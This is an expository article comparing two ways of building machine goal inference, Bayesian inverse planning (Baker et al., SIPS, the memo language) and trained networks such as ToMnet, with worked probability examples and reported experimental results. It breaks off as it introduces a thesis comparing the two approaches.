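# Inferring goals with explicit models of agents or with trained networks

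## Two ways to build a system that infers goals

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions, words and situation. Psychologists treat it as part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and goals to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Computer scientists want to build it into machines that help people, because people seldom say everything they want.

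A woman opens a kitchen cupboard, takes out four plates and carries them to the dining table. Someone standing in the doorway will probably conclude that she is laying the table for four, and may go and get the forks. The onlooker saw only her hands, the plates and a short walk, and inferred the meal, the four diners and the need for forks.

Other purposes fit the same walk. She may be packing for a move and want a flat surface for wrapping, or she may want the serving dish at the back of the cupboard, or be about to wipe the shelf. A second trip narrows the possibilities, since forks suggest dinner and old newspaper suggests packing, but even a fully laid table could be for a photograph. Her beliefs matter as much as her wishes. If she expects four people and one has cancelled, a useful helper would tell her, while one who attends only to her movements will bring a fourth fork. *Structured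 Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) points out that any finite stretch of behaviour is consistent with many combinations of mental states, and that outside a simulation nobody gives the observer the right answer.

Small children can still infer goals in simple cases. The 2022 review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes an experiment by Liszkowski and colleagues in which an adult was writing with a marker. The marker fell off the table without the adult seeing it, and the adult began to search. Infants of 12 to 18 months pointed to the marker or fetched it, and ignored the other objects nearby.

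The observer is whatever infers the goals, such as a person, a program or a robot. Its goal space is the set of goals it considers possible. If that set includes making dinner and cleaning shelves but not moving house, the observer will never conclude that the woman is packing, however much newspaper she brings. An agent model is an explicit account of how goals and beliefs produce actions, such as the assumption that people take short routes to what they want.

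Researchers have built such observers in two ways. One is to write down a model of an agent and reason backwards through it from actions to goals. In inverse planning, the best-known method of this kind, the observer computes the probability of each goal from how well planning for that goal explains the observed actions. The other is to train an end-to-end network, which learns the whole mapping from inputs to outputs and has no hand-written agent model. The standard example is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues trained on the behaviour of simulated agents in 2018. Any representation of goals in such a network develops because it improves the network's predictions.

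Amortized inference combines the two approaches. Planning for every candidate goal is slow, so one can train a network to compute in one pass the answer that the slower procedure would give. The finished system is a network, but its ability to infer goals comes from the explicit model used to train it.

### The case for building the model in

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued for explicit structure in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They distinguished two conceptions of intelligence. The first emphasizes prediction, and treats learning as finding the features shared by situations with the same label or reward. In the second, which emphasizes models of the world, a learner builds a causal model and uses it to explain events, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. They considered human thought fundamentally of the second kind. They listed "intuitive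 psychology", the infant's expectation that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently, among its earliest components.

One argument for explicit agent models uses a scene in which agent A heads for a box and agent B moves into the way. Infants and adults tend to see B as hindering A, and a program could reach the same judgment by scoring any agent that stops another from completing its path as bad. But if A is already known to be a villain, blocking A may be good. If the box holds something harmful and A doesn't know it, B is protecting A. If A does know and wants the thing anyway, B is being paternalistic. B's movements are the same in every case. An observer that relies on cues needs another exception for each case, while an observer with an agent model only has to change what it assumes A believes or wants, and can then reason as before.

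This is a good argument against short lists of cues, but it is less decisive against a large network trained on varied scenes, which isn't limited to a short list. Lake and colleagues accepted that deep networks, given a very large number of example trajectories, might approximate infants' reasoning without learning anything about goals as such. But they doubted that this would carry over to new settings, goals or beliefs. They said that nobody had yet applied deep networks to scenarios of this kind when they wrote.

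Lake and colleagues used the example of Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping between moving ice floes. A network that DeepMind researchers published in 2015 trained on about 924 hours of play but reached less than a tenth of the performance of a professional gamer who had practiced for about two hours. Improved versions reached 83% and then 96%, still with far more practice than the gamer had. Two members of Lake's team watched an expert on video for about two minutes, then matched or beat the professional's average after at most 15 to 20 minutes of their own play. An informal trial with two players is weak evidence, but Lake and colleagues' explanation of the result relies on goal inference. A viewer who sees the expert avoid the birds infers that the expert considers them dangerous, and so can learn about the danger without losing a life in the game.

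They also listed new instructions that a human player could follow immediately: get the lowest possible score, die as quickly as you can, or beat your friend, but only just. The network would need retraining for each one, and they expected that even changing the objects' colours would make it play much worse.

Still, they did not reject networks. They recommended amortized inference to make rich models fast enough to use, and they called themselves agnostic about whether the key ingredients are innate, learned or built in by an engineer. They claimed that a humanlike machine must end up with representations of agents, goals and efficiency, wherever it gets them.

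### The case for learning it

Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind took up that agnosticism in a published reply, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*. They agreed that humanlike intelligence depends on rich internal models, including models of other minds, but disagreed about who should build them. An autonomous agent, in their sense, learns its own models and how to use them, with as little hand-engineering as possible.

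The main reason Botvinick and colleagues gave was that designers can write detailed models for only a few domains. Lake and colleagues had concentrated on physics and theory of mind. Botvinick and colleagues observed that designers can copy from a mature science in these fields but in few others, and asked who could write a comparably detailed model of human dialogue, architecture, Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

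This puts theory of mind on the list of things an engineer can design by hand, which concedes only part of goal inference to hand-written models. An engineer may well be able to write down the general scheme in which beliefs and desires produce actions. But an observer also needs to know that four plates suggest a meal, that forks usually follow, and that newspaper suggests a removal van. This is the same sort of knowledge as knowledge of cuisine and ice skating, and hand-written models take much more work to build when they have to include it.

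In their reply, Botvinick and colleagues also questioned whether a learned model should mirror the truth. They argued that a model is valuable because it helps an agent act well, so it should be only as detailed as the agent's tasks require, and training on those tasks is a direct way to reach that level of detail. Learned systems can also include prior knowledge. Image networks, for example, have a built-in assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. Botvinick and colleagues favoured generic assumptions of this kind, which leave the particulars to be learned, and they named extracting knowledge from limited data as a key remaining challenge.

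Rich Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a more sweeping version in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from the history of the field that researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and pleases them. In the long run, however, progress levels off and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which uses ever more computation for search and learning. His cases were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. His conclusion applies directly to agent models, because he listed "multiple agents", along with space, objects and symmetries, among the things designers should stop building in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*, where he remarked that Sutton's thesis suited the way many newcomers to AI were already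 thinking.

Sutton's lesson may not fully apply to goal inference, because in all four of his cases a system that learns at scale has a score to improve. A chess program wins or loses, and a transcript of speech can be checked against the words spoken. But there is no label for what the woman with the plates in the kitchen wants. One can train a network to predict what she does next, which anyone can record, but the network may predict it well without separating what she wants from what she believes.

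Inverse planning relies on search, one of the two methods that Sutton recommends, because it has to work out a plan for every goal it considers. It can use more computation by considering more goals or planning further ahead. Sutton's objection applies to what the designer builds in, the fixed notion of what an agent is and what it might want. But he grants that built-in knowledge always helps at first, so his argument gives little guidance to someone who needs a working assistant soon.

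### Four questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement persists because "better" can mean at least four things when people ask which approach is better. It can mean more accurate, so that the system infers the right goal more often in cases like those it was built for. Sutton's history is mostly about performance in this sense. It can also mean needing less data, which is what the Frostbite comparison measures. The other two meanings are handling new situations well and being easy to inspect, and both are more complicated than they sound.

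A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tuned on and those it encounters later. An inverse planner should handle a new floor plan well because it computes efficient routes for each layout. But if the person it observes is tired, forgetful or showing off to guests, its assumption about how people act may be wrong in every room. A network trained on many examples of forgetful people may handle forgetfulness well but fail when the plates are a different colour. Reporting that one system "generalizes" and another does not is therefore of little use without specifying what changed.

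The explicit approach is designed in a way that makes it easier for a person to inspect why the observer settled on a goal, and to correct the inference. Doering and colleagues note that an inverse planner represents beliefs and desires as separate variables, so one can ask what the agent would do if it believed that a certain place was closed, while the internal codes of a network like ToMnet need not correspond to any particular belief or desire. They also acknowledge that the designer of an inverse planner must specify by hand how the world works and how agents choose, and that such specifications rarely hold outside controlled settings. A readable variable can also hold a wrong value, as when the planner assigns a 94% probability to dinner but the agent has a different goal.

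An observer can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, and the two camps have tended to focus on different ones. Lake and colleagues emphasized how much data a system needs and how well it handles new situations. Botvinick and colleagues emphasized the labour of writing a model for every domain. Comparisons usually leave this labour out, though a model has to be written before it can be tested.

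### Counting what each side was given

A reviewer of an early draft told Lake and colleagues that the Frostbite comparison was unfair because the human player has years of experience with games, objects and other people, while the network starts from nothing. They agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine meant to learn as people do needs a comparable head start.

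Botvinick and colleagues applied the same accounting to the explicit models. Lake and two co-authors had earlier built a program that learns a new handwritten character from a single example. It needed practice on only five alphabets, about 150 characters, to reach human level. The best network classifiers, given the same five alphabets, made errors on 23% of trials, compared with 4% for people. But the 150 characters leave out most of what the program was given, including the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes, which the networks lacked. The program's designers knew about strokes from a lifetime of writing, so Botvinick and colleagues argued that the program depends on the human designer's own "pretraining". Lake and colleagues acknowledged that some of the structure their program exploits was built in, and that a humanlike system ought eventually to learn it.

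A system that infers goals can draw on three main kinds of information: the rules of the world, a list of possible goals, and training data. The rules include the map, what each action does, and the penalty for taking it. An inverse planner is usually given these rules directly, while a network has to learn them from examples. Both can be given the list of goals, since a network trained to choose among 24 destinations has that list as its 24 possible outputs. Training data includes whatever the system learned from before the experiment began. For example, a language model that has never seen the test kitchen has still read many descriptions of people laying tables.

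Doering and colleagues' simulation, in which agents walk to one of 24 places, shows how much can depend on such entries. Their inverse planner received the distances between places, a record of where each agent had gone before, and a rule that agents tend to step towards their goal. The simulator generated its walks by nearly the same rule, so the researchers treat this planner as an approximate upper limit on performance rather than an ordinary competitor. The networks received no such rule and learned from simulated walks labelled with the true destination. Some also learned from labels for what each agent wanted and believed. Data on real pedestrians include neither the rule nor these labels.

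## Inferring goals by reasoning backwards through a planner

Inverse planning relies on a planner, a program that takes a goal and finds actions that reach it efficiently. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) applied inverse planning to figures moving around a simple animated world.

The observer starts by listing the goals it considers possible. It gives each one a prior probability, P(g), for how likely that goal was before the agent did anything. It then plans for each goal, which yields the cost of reaching it from any position. From these costs it works out P(actions | g), the probability that an agent with goal g would have done what this agent did. Bayes' rule combines the two:

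P(g | actions) ∝ P(actions | g) × P(g)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every goal on its list, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To get P(actions | g), the observer needs an assumption about how closely agents stick to good plans. If it expected perfection, a single wasted step would rule out the agent's true goal for good. Inverse planners therefore usually assume noisy rationality, meaning that better actions are more likely but not certain:

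P(action | g) ∝ exp(−β × remaining cost)

The remaining cost is the lowest total cost of any route to g that begins with that action. The parameter β describes how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, and when β is large, the agent almost always takes the best one.

### A corridor with two ends

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, three steps from A at one end and three steps from B at the other. Each step costs 1, β is 1, and the observer gives A and B equal priors. The agent takes one step towards A.

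An agent that wants A needs three steps in total if it starts towards A and five if it starts the other way. The probability of the observed step towards A is therefore exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)) = 0.881 if the goal is A, and 0.119 if the goal is B. Because the priors are equal, the posterior probability of A is also 0.881. After a second step towards A, the likelihoods are 0.881 × 0.881 = 0.776 under A and 0.119 × 0.119 = 0.014 under B, so the posterior probability of A rises to 0.982.

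Then the agent takes one step back, and A returns to 0.881, its value after the first step. A forward step and a backward step cancel out, so in this corridor the observer's conclusion depends only on where the agent is standing. The formula treats the turn as an isolated mistake, while a person watching might find it informative and wonder whether the agent had forgotten something.

With β = 0.5, the probability of goal A is only 0.731 after the first step and reaches 0.881 after the second. An observer that expects erratic behaviour needs to see more steps before it reaches the same conclusion.

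A prior can outweigh the evidence from a step or two. If the agent goes to B nine times out of ten, then with β = 1 the first step towards A raises the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.451, so B is still slightly more likely. The second step raises the probability of A to 0.858.

The list of goals has a less visible effect. Suppose the corridor continues past A to a door, C. Every step towards A is then equally a step towards C, so with equal priors, A and C each have a probability of 0.495 after two steps. An observer without C on its list gives A a probability of 0.982 after the same two steps, and nothing in its calculation shows that a goal is missing.

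The observer can also use its conclusions to predict what comes next by averaging over the goals. After the first step in the original corridor, the chance that the next step is also towards A is 0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119, or 0.790.

### Do people's judgments follow the formula?

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared this kind of calculation with human judgments. Sixteen people from MIT's subject pool watched a dot move around a grid of 17 by 9 squares containing a wall and three goals marked A, B and C. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters. The animation paused partway along the path, and the viewers rated how likely each letter was to be the goal. The 99 distinct clips varied the position of C, the path, and whether the wall had a gap.

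When the wall is solid, an agent going round it could equally well be heading for A or B, since both lie on the far side. When the wall has a gap and the agent still goes round, B becomes less likely, because an agent that wanted B would have taken the short cut. The viewers and the inverse planners both drew this conclusion. The planners needed no rule about gaps, because they could compare the agent's route with the shorter one to B through the gap.

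Baker and colleagues tested four models against the viewers' ratings. The model that allowed the goal to change, with a small probability after each action, had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.97. A heuristic that considered only the agent's latest movement reached 0.96. A model that allowed one intermediate stop before the final goal reached 0.93, and one that assumed a single fixed goal reached 0.82.

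The four models made similar predictions on most of the clips, and the heuristic reached 0.96 even though it ignores almost the whole path. Baker and colleagues found that its errors came from a small set of clips in which the latest movement was ambiguous but the whole path was not. In one of these, the agent had gone round a wall with a gap, and its last few steps fitted goals A and B equally well. Viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic rated them nearly equal. In a similar clip, the agent then turned clearly towards B. Viewers switched to B at once, but the single-goal model still favoured A because of the earlier evidence.

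The heuristic still uses planned routes to score the latest step, because Baker and colleagues built it as a version of the changing-goal model in which the goal may change after every action. Its success therefore suggests that viewers seldom needed to remember the path in these clips, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have inferred the goals without planning.

A second experiment separated the models more clearly. Another 16 people saw each path up to its last pause and judged what the agent's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlation with their judgments was 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.91 for the heuristic, but only 0.57 for the single-goal model and 0.58 for the intermediate-stop model. Those two models assume one final goal for the whole path, so their inferences were the same at every point along it, while people's judgments changed.

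The best-fitting value of β also fell, from 2.0 to 0.5 for the changing-goal model, as if people now thought the aliens were more erratic. Baker and colleagues suggested that the new instructions may have encouraged this by mentioning that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. If a sentence in the instructions can change β, a designer can hardly measure it once and reuse that value everywhere.

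### Agents that cannot see everything

The maze models assume that the agent knows where everything is, so they can't explain why someone would walk towards an object that isn't there. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to such cases.

In the main scenario, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food, even though the Mexican truck isn't there, and that he had thought it was probably round the corner.

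The observer reaches this conclusion by considering combinations of desires and initial beliefs. For each combination, it models what the student can see from each position, how this changes his beliefs, and what he would then plan to do. A student who liked Korean food best would have wasted the walk, and one who liked Lebanese best would not have turned back. A preference for Mexican, together with a belief that the truck might be there, explains the whole path. The agent model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical description of someone acting on incomplete information.

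In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people recruited online saw 19 paths but not the food carts. They knew which food the agent preferred and had to work out from his path where each cart stood, given that some might be closed.

Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three alternatives by measuring how well each one's ratings correlated with people's. The first alternative assumed that the agent already knew where every truck was, and the second assumed that walking took no effort. The third had no model of the agent and predicted ratings directly from features of the agent's motion, using weights fitted to people's answers.

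| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion features with fitted weights | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing either beliefs or costs from the model also worsens its judgments about desires, which supports the claim that people infer beliefs and desires together. The motion model, which uses only features of the movement, is a more serious rival than the researchers' conclusions suggest, because it matches people's belief ratings about as well as the full model does. Baker and colleagues replied that its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation inside each. The motion model also needed 10 fitted weights for the first experiment and a new set of 48 for the second, whereas the full model carried over to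 the second task even though its designers had not built it for that task.

Two details weaken the headline figures a little. The 73 scenarios belong to seven types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back", and once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions about desires had no detectable correlation with people's ratings (0.07). The overall correlation of 0.91 therefore comes from distinguishing the seven types. People's desire ratings hardly varied within a type, though, so there was little left to predict. The researchers also left out five scenarios whose paths made no sense for a rational agent, and a model that assumes rationality should do worst on those.

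All these correlations measure agreement with human observers, who may be wrong. Baker and colleagues noted that people may expect others to be rational in situations where they are not. An inverse planner could therefore match observers' judgments perfectly and still infer the wrong goal. A later section on wrong agent models covers this problem.

### Agents that plan only part of the way

The models so far work out in advance how an ideal agent would pursue each goal, and then add noise. But people usually think a few moves ahead, act, and think again, and sometimes they get stuck. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a method whose agent model includes this behavior.

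The agent in SIPS has a search budget, the number of situations it may examine before it has to act. The budget varies at random, and very long searches are unlikely. The agent searches until the budget runs out, favouring situations that look close to the goal, and then carries out a partial plan towards a promising situation. It searches again only when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

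SIPS infers goals by particle filtering. A particle is one complete hypothesis about the agent, such as "she wants the blue gem and is now on her way to the first key". The program starts with a set of particles drawn from the prior, ten per goal in the main tests. When a new observation arrives, it moves each hypothetical agent forward one step and gives more weight to the particles that predicted what happened. If a particle's plan has run out, the program extends it a little. When too few particles carry most of the weight, the program drops low-weight particles and copies high-weight ones. Because the hypothetical agents plan as they go, the program doesn't have to compute a full plan for every goal before it starts.

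SIPS can also infer an agent's goal from a failed attempt. In one test domain, an agent moves through a maze with three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one run, the agent is trying to reach the blue gem but uses its first key on the nearest door, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys, so it can no longer succeed. Some earlier methods cannot infer the goal from a path like this because they assume the goal is always achievable. SIPS can, because a hypothetical agent that searches only a short way ahead makes the same mistake. SIPS ruled out the red gem when the agent walked past its door, and settled on blue when the agent unlocked the wrong door on the way to the blue gem.

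SIPS also differs from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning when an agent turns back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two, using a version of the baseline that plans fully for each goal and then applies the same noise rule as in the corridor. In one maze, the agent set out with one key and then went back for a second, which it needed for the blue gem. The baseline still gave the yellow gem a high probability after the agent turned round, because it treated the backward steps as random errors. SIPS places the randomness in the planning, so one short-sighted plan can account for a whole run of steps, and a reversal suggests that the agent has made a new plan. Across ten paths, the correlation with human judgments was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the baseline, though only eight people took part in this pilot.

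The researchers then measured accuracy and speed in four domains. They ran two versions of the baseline, one usable in practice and one that received the observed paths in advance so that it could focus its planning on the situations that would occur. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step.

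| Domain | SIPS | Full planning | Full planning, paths known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.55 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 86%, 0.12 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.01 s |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 91%, 4.15 s | 56%, 63.6 s | 96%, 2.12 s |
| Intrusion detection (20 goals) | 87%, 28.0 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.00 s |

The taxi world has only 125 possible states, so full planning finishes quickly and does better than SIPS. In the maze and in intrusion detection, where the agent is attacking computer servers, the usable baseline does no better than picking a goal at random because it had not finished planning. Those two results show that SIPS is practical where full planning is not, but they are weak evidence about which agent model is more accurate.

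The baseline that knew the paths is a better test of that. At this stage it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four domains, but SIPS was ahead in three of them after a quarter of the path, when an assistant would have more time to help.

SIPS also had an advantage in these tests, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the imperfect paths with the same agent model that SIPS assumes. The results were encouraging when five people supplied the paths instead, though that is a small sample. Late in the path, SIPS still ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in Block Words.

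### What inverse planning costs

A program that considers every goal has to plan for each one. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) estimate that the computation required is roughly the number of goals times the planning budget per step times the number of steps. Doubling the number of goals therefore doubles the computation, and there can be hundreds of goals. In Block Words, where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, nine to 11 blocks can spell between about 150 and 800 English words. The 2020 tests of SIPS used five possible words.

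Someone also has to write the list of possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that people's possible goals are effectively infinite, and that their method treated each goal as final, although people's goals are often steps towards something else.

The last drawback is how much of a programmer's time these models take. SIPS uses the same inference code in every domain, but a person has to describe each domain in a formal planning language, stating what every action requires and what it changes. The food-truck model needed the parking rules, the sightlines around the buildings and the penalty for each step. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, an article about a recent programming language, reports that writing the code for a model of this kind could take weeks, and that the finished model sometimes took days to return results. Botvinick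 and colleagues objected to this kind of labour in 2017.

### Proposing goals from half-finished work

If you see a friend fill a kettle and boil it, you think of tea without considering everything people do in kitchens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based a method on this idea in 2024. As an agent finishes parts of its task, their program uses those parts to suggest complete goals, then uses inverse planning to check whether those goals explain the agent's actions.

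In their version of Block Words, the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. Suppose the agent has put I on top of N and K. The program completes the fragment using statistics about which letters often occur together, and suggests "pink". The agent then puts T on top of P. Completion alone would still suggest "pink", because I, N and K haven't moved. But an agent who wanted P for "pink" would not put another block on top of it, so inverse planning lowers the probability of that word.

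At each step the program proposes a few new words, works out how well each explains all of the agent's actions so far, and adds them to the words it already had. It then reduces the collection to a fixed number of particles. It also corrects for how it found the words, so that a word doesn't gain probability merely because the program was more likely to propose it.

The researchers gave 16 scenarios to 100 people, who typed in their guesses and could add or remove words as the tower grew. They measured the overlap between the guesses and each model's probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Guesses from one half of the participants overlapped with those from the other half by 0.44. The combined method scored between 0.33 and 0.36, full inverse planning over all 145 to 807 possible words scored 0.31, and completion alone scored between 0.30 and 0.32.

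The differences are small, but in scenarios where the obvious completion made no sense given the agent's moves, people and the combined method were both considerably more accurate than completion alone. In another scenario, the first few moves wrongly suggested "atom" and "custom". People kept these guesses, and so did the combined method when it tracked only two words at a time, the setting that best matched people overall. Tracking so few words saves computation, but an assistant using this method would make some of the same mistakes as people.

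The rules for suggesting words also require some hand-building. The best version tries to complete the tower that the agent touched last. If that fails, it checks whether the agent moved a block to reach one underneath. When the program tracked two words, using a cruder rule that picked any tower on the table lowered the overlap with people from 0.354 to 0.294, below the score for full inverse planning. Spelling is also an unusually favourable case, because half a word gives a lot of information about the rest. For wider domains, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned to take the statistics from language models, an approach that a later section covers.

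### A programming language for agent models

The other attempt reduces the programmer's work. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced memo, a language for writing models of people who think about other people. Memo has commands such as "thinks", "chooses" and "observes" instead of general ones such as "if" and "while".

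In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) argued that memo is itself a formal theory of mind. They pointed out that earlier models each describe a particular agent in a particular task, such as a student choosing among food trucks. A theory of mind has to be more general, because people use the same one to understand the student, a chess opponent and a friend.

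In their running example, Ali is choosing a bar after work. One line of memo specifies that he picks each bar with probability proportional to exp(quality − distance), which is the noisy-rationality rule with the benefit of each bar included. Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know where he will go. A few more lines describe what she thinks about his choice and how she then chooses her own bar.

This is easy to get wrong in an ordinary probabilistic language. Suppose there are two bars and Ali is equally likely to visit either. Zoe can't know which he will choose, so the chance that they meet is one half. A programmer might write that Zoe's choice is better, by 10 units, if it matches Ali's. But an ordinary language treats this as two random choices with a bonus for matching, and adjusts both. The chance of meeting comes out at 0.99995, as if Zoe knew or could influence Ali's choice. Chandra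 and colleagues write that even experienced programmers often make such mistakes. In memo, each choice belongs to a named agent, and a program won't run if Zoe acts on something she doesn't know.

MIT reports that memo programs can be up to three times shorter than their predecessors and, in some cases, 3,000 times faster. The software's PyPI page, *memo*, describes a 15-line solver for POMDPs, the type of model used in the food-truck example. These are the developers' own best-case figures, but even a much smaller gain would make agent models quicker to try out and discard.

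A programmer using memo has to supply knowledge of the world, such as the list of bars, how good each one is and how far Ali would have to walk. Chandra and colleagues intended this, because they hold that the rules of a game or the solidity of walls are not part of a theory of mind and should come from elsewhere. In the example of the woman with the four plates, the programmer would have to supply the fact that people put plates on a table before a meal.

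## ToMnet: a network that learns to predict agents from examples

A designer who writes an agent model has to decide beforehand what agents are like. Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind, who introduced ToMnet in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), instead wanted the network to learn from scratch both what agents are like and how to draw conclusions about them. They contrasted this approach with inverse planning. Botvinick, who had replied to Lake and colleagues the year before, was a coauthor.

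There was also a practical reason to learn from examples. Many of the agents someone may want to predict are themselves trained networks, and nobody can write down beforehand how those make decisions. People predict one another without knowing anything about neurons, so an observer might be able to do the same with machines.

The method is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. ToMnet is trained on a large population of simulated agents but observes only a little of each one's behavior. To predict them well, it has to learn what agents in this population generally do, which serves as its prior, and how to adjust quickly to an individual.

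### One agent, three networks

The agents move through mazes of 11 by 11 squares, with randomly placed walls and coloured objects. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions or stay where it is.

Suppose ToMnet has a recording of one past episode, in which the agent started next to an orange object, ignored it, and walked round a wall to a blue one. The first of ToMnet's three parts, the character network, turns the recording into a short list of numbers that summarizes this agent, though nobody specifies what the numbers should stand for. If there are several past episodes, the network processes each separately and adds the results.

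The same agent then enters a new maze, with the walls and objects in different places, and takes a few steps. The mental-state network receives these steps and the character summary as input and produces a second summary that applies only to the current episode. This summary might reflect where the agent is heading or where it last saw something.

The prediction network receives both summaries and the current layout of the maze. It outputs a probability for each next move, a probability that the agent will eventually pick up each object, and a forecast of the squares the agent will visit. Training compares these predictions with what the agent did and adjusts all three parts together. If ToMnet predicted that the agent would take the orange object but it took the blue one, training also adjusts the character network, so that next time the summary will show more clearly that an agent ignored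 a nearby orange object.

The prediction about objects makes this problem easier than the one in the kitchen. These agents pick up the objects they want, so a recording of their behaviour usually ends by showing the goal. This gave ToMnet a training signal very close to a goal label.

### Random agents, goal-seekers and false beliefs

The agents in the first population had no goals. Each chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, regardless of the maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities. When the distribution's parameter α is close to 0, an agent repeats one action almost all the time, and when α is large, it uses all five about equally.

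In this case the ideal prediction has a simple formula. If the observer has seen N actions, and n of them were "up", then

P(next action is up) = (α + n) / (5α + N)

Before seeing any actions, the observer should give each one a probability of 0.2. After a single "up", the correct probability of another "up" depends heavily on the population. With α = 0.01 it is 1.01 / 1.05 = 0.96, because an agent that goes up once will nearly always go up again. With α = 3 it is 4 / 16 = 0.25, because one action is weak evidence of what such an agent will do next.

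ToMnet's predictions came close to the ideal ones, although nobody had given it the formula or the value of α. This is good evidence that a network can learn a prior from examples and combine it properly with observations. However, the prior it learns will be wrong for agents from outside the population it trained on. An observer that has learned α = 0.01 will be 96% sure of the next move of an agent about which it should be only 25% sure. ToMnet did best on the kind of agent it had trained on, and when the researchers trained it on several kinds, it learned to adapt to whichever kind it was watching.

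The agents in the second population had goals. Each had its own fixed preferences among the objects, received a small penalty for each step, and planned the best route. Given one past episode of an agent in a maze, ToMnet could predict fairly well which object that agent would go for in another maze, and more episodes improved the predictions. These agents are almost exactly what an inverse planner assumes, so an inverse planner given the step penalties would have been a natural baseline. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not run one, so it is unclear how much accuracy ToMnet lost by having to learn the penalties.

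They then replaced the planners with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, some of them blind and some without memory. ToMnet's summaries of these agents tended to group them by favourite object, though it had not been trained to do so.

The last population was used to test false beliefs. In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children, a doll called Sally hides a marble and leaves the room. While Sally is away, another doll, Anne, moves it. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say that Sally will look where she left the marble.

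In the maze version, an agent had to reach a star before it could collect its favourite object. Occasionally, the objects instantly swapped places when the agent reached the star. The agents could see only a few squares around them, so they missed any swap that happened further away and walked back to where their favourite object had been. ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, including the object's new position, but it still predicted that the agent would go back to the old one. Its predictions changed a lot when a swap was close to the agent but little when it was distant, which matched the agents' behaviour.

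In another experiment, the agents also reported where they thought each object was, and ToMnet learned to predict those reports. It needed the reports as training labels, but recordings of people shopping or cooking rarely include such reports.

### New agents from familiar populations

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on agents and mazes that it had not encountered in training, so it can't have succeeded by memorizing individuals. But the new agents came from the same kinds of population as the old ones, and the new mazes had the same size, objects and rules. Swaps were rare in training, but ToMnet could still learn from them that agents walk back to the old place. Children who pass the Sally-Anne test have usually not seen hundreds of examples of someone returning to the wrong basket beforehand.

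These experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how ToMnet handles unfamiliar individuals, but very little about how it handles distribution shift. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Standoff* that ToMnet's success is limited to test cases that resemble the training cases. They base this on tests with simple animations, which the next section covers.

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) found little work comparing trained networks with inverse planners on the same problems. It describes networks as hard to interpret and needing a lot of data, and Bayesian models as hard to extend once built.

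### A trained network against an inverse planner

Mann's MIT master's thesis, *Neural Bayesian goal inference for symbolic planning domains* (2021), makes one of the few direct comparisons of the two approaches. She trained networks to infer goals in several planning domains and compared their accuracy and speed with those of SIPS, an inverse planner that simulates agents who plan only part of the way. Mann had helped Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop SIPS.

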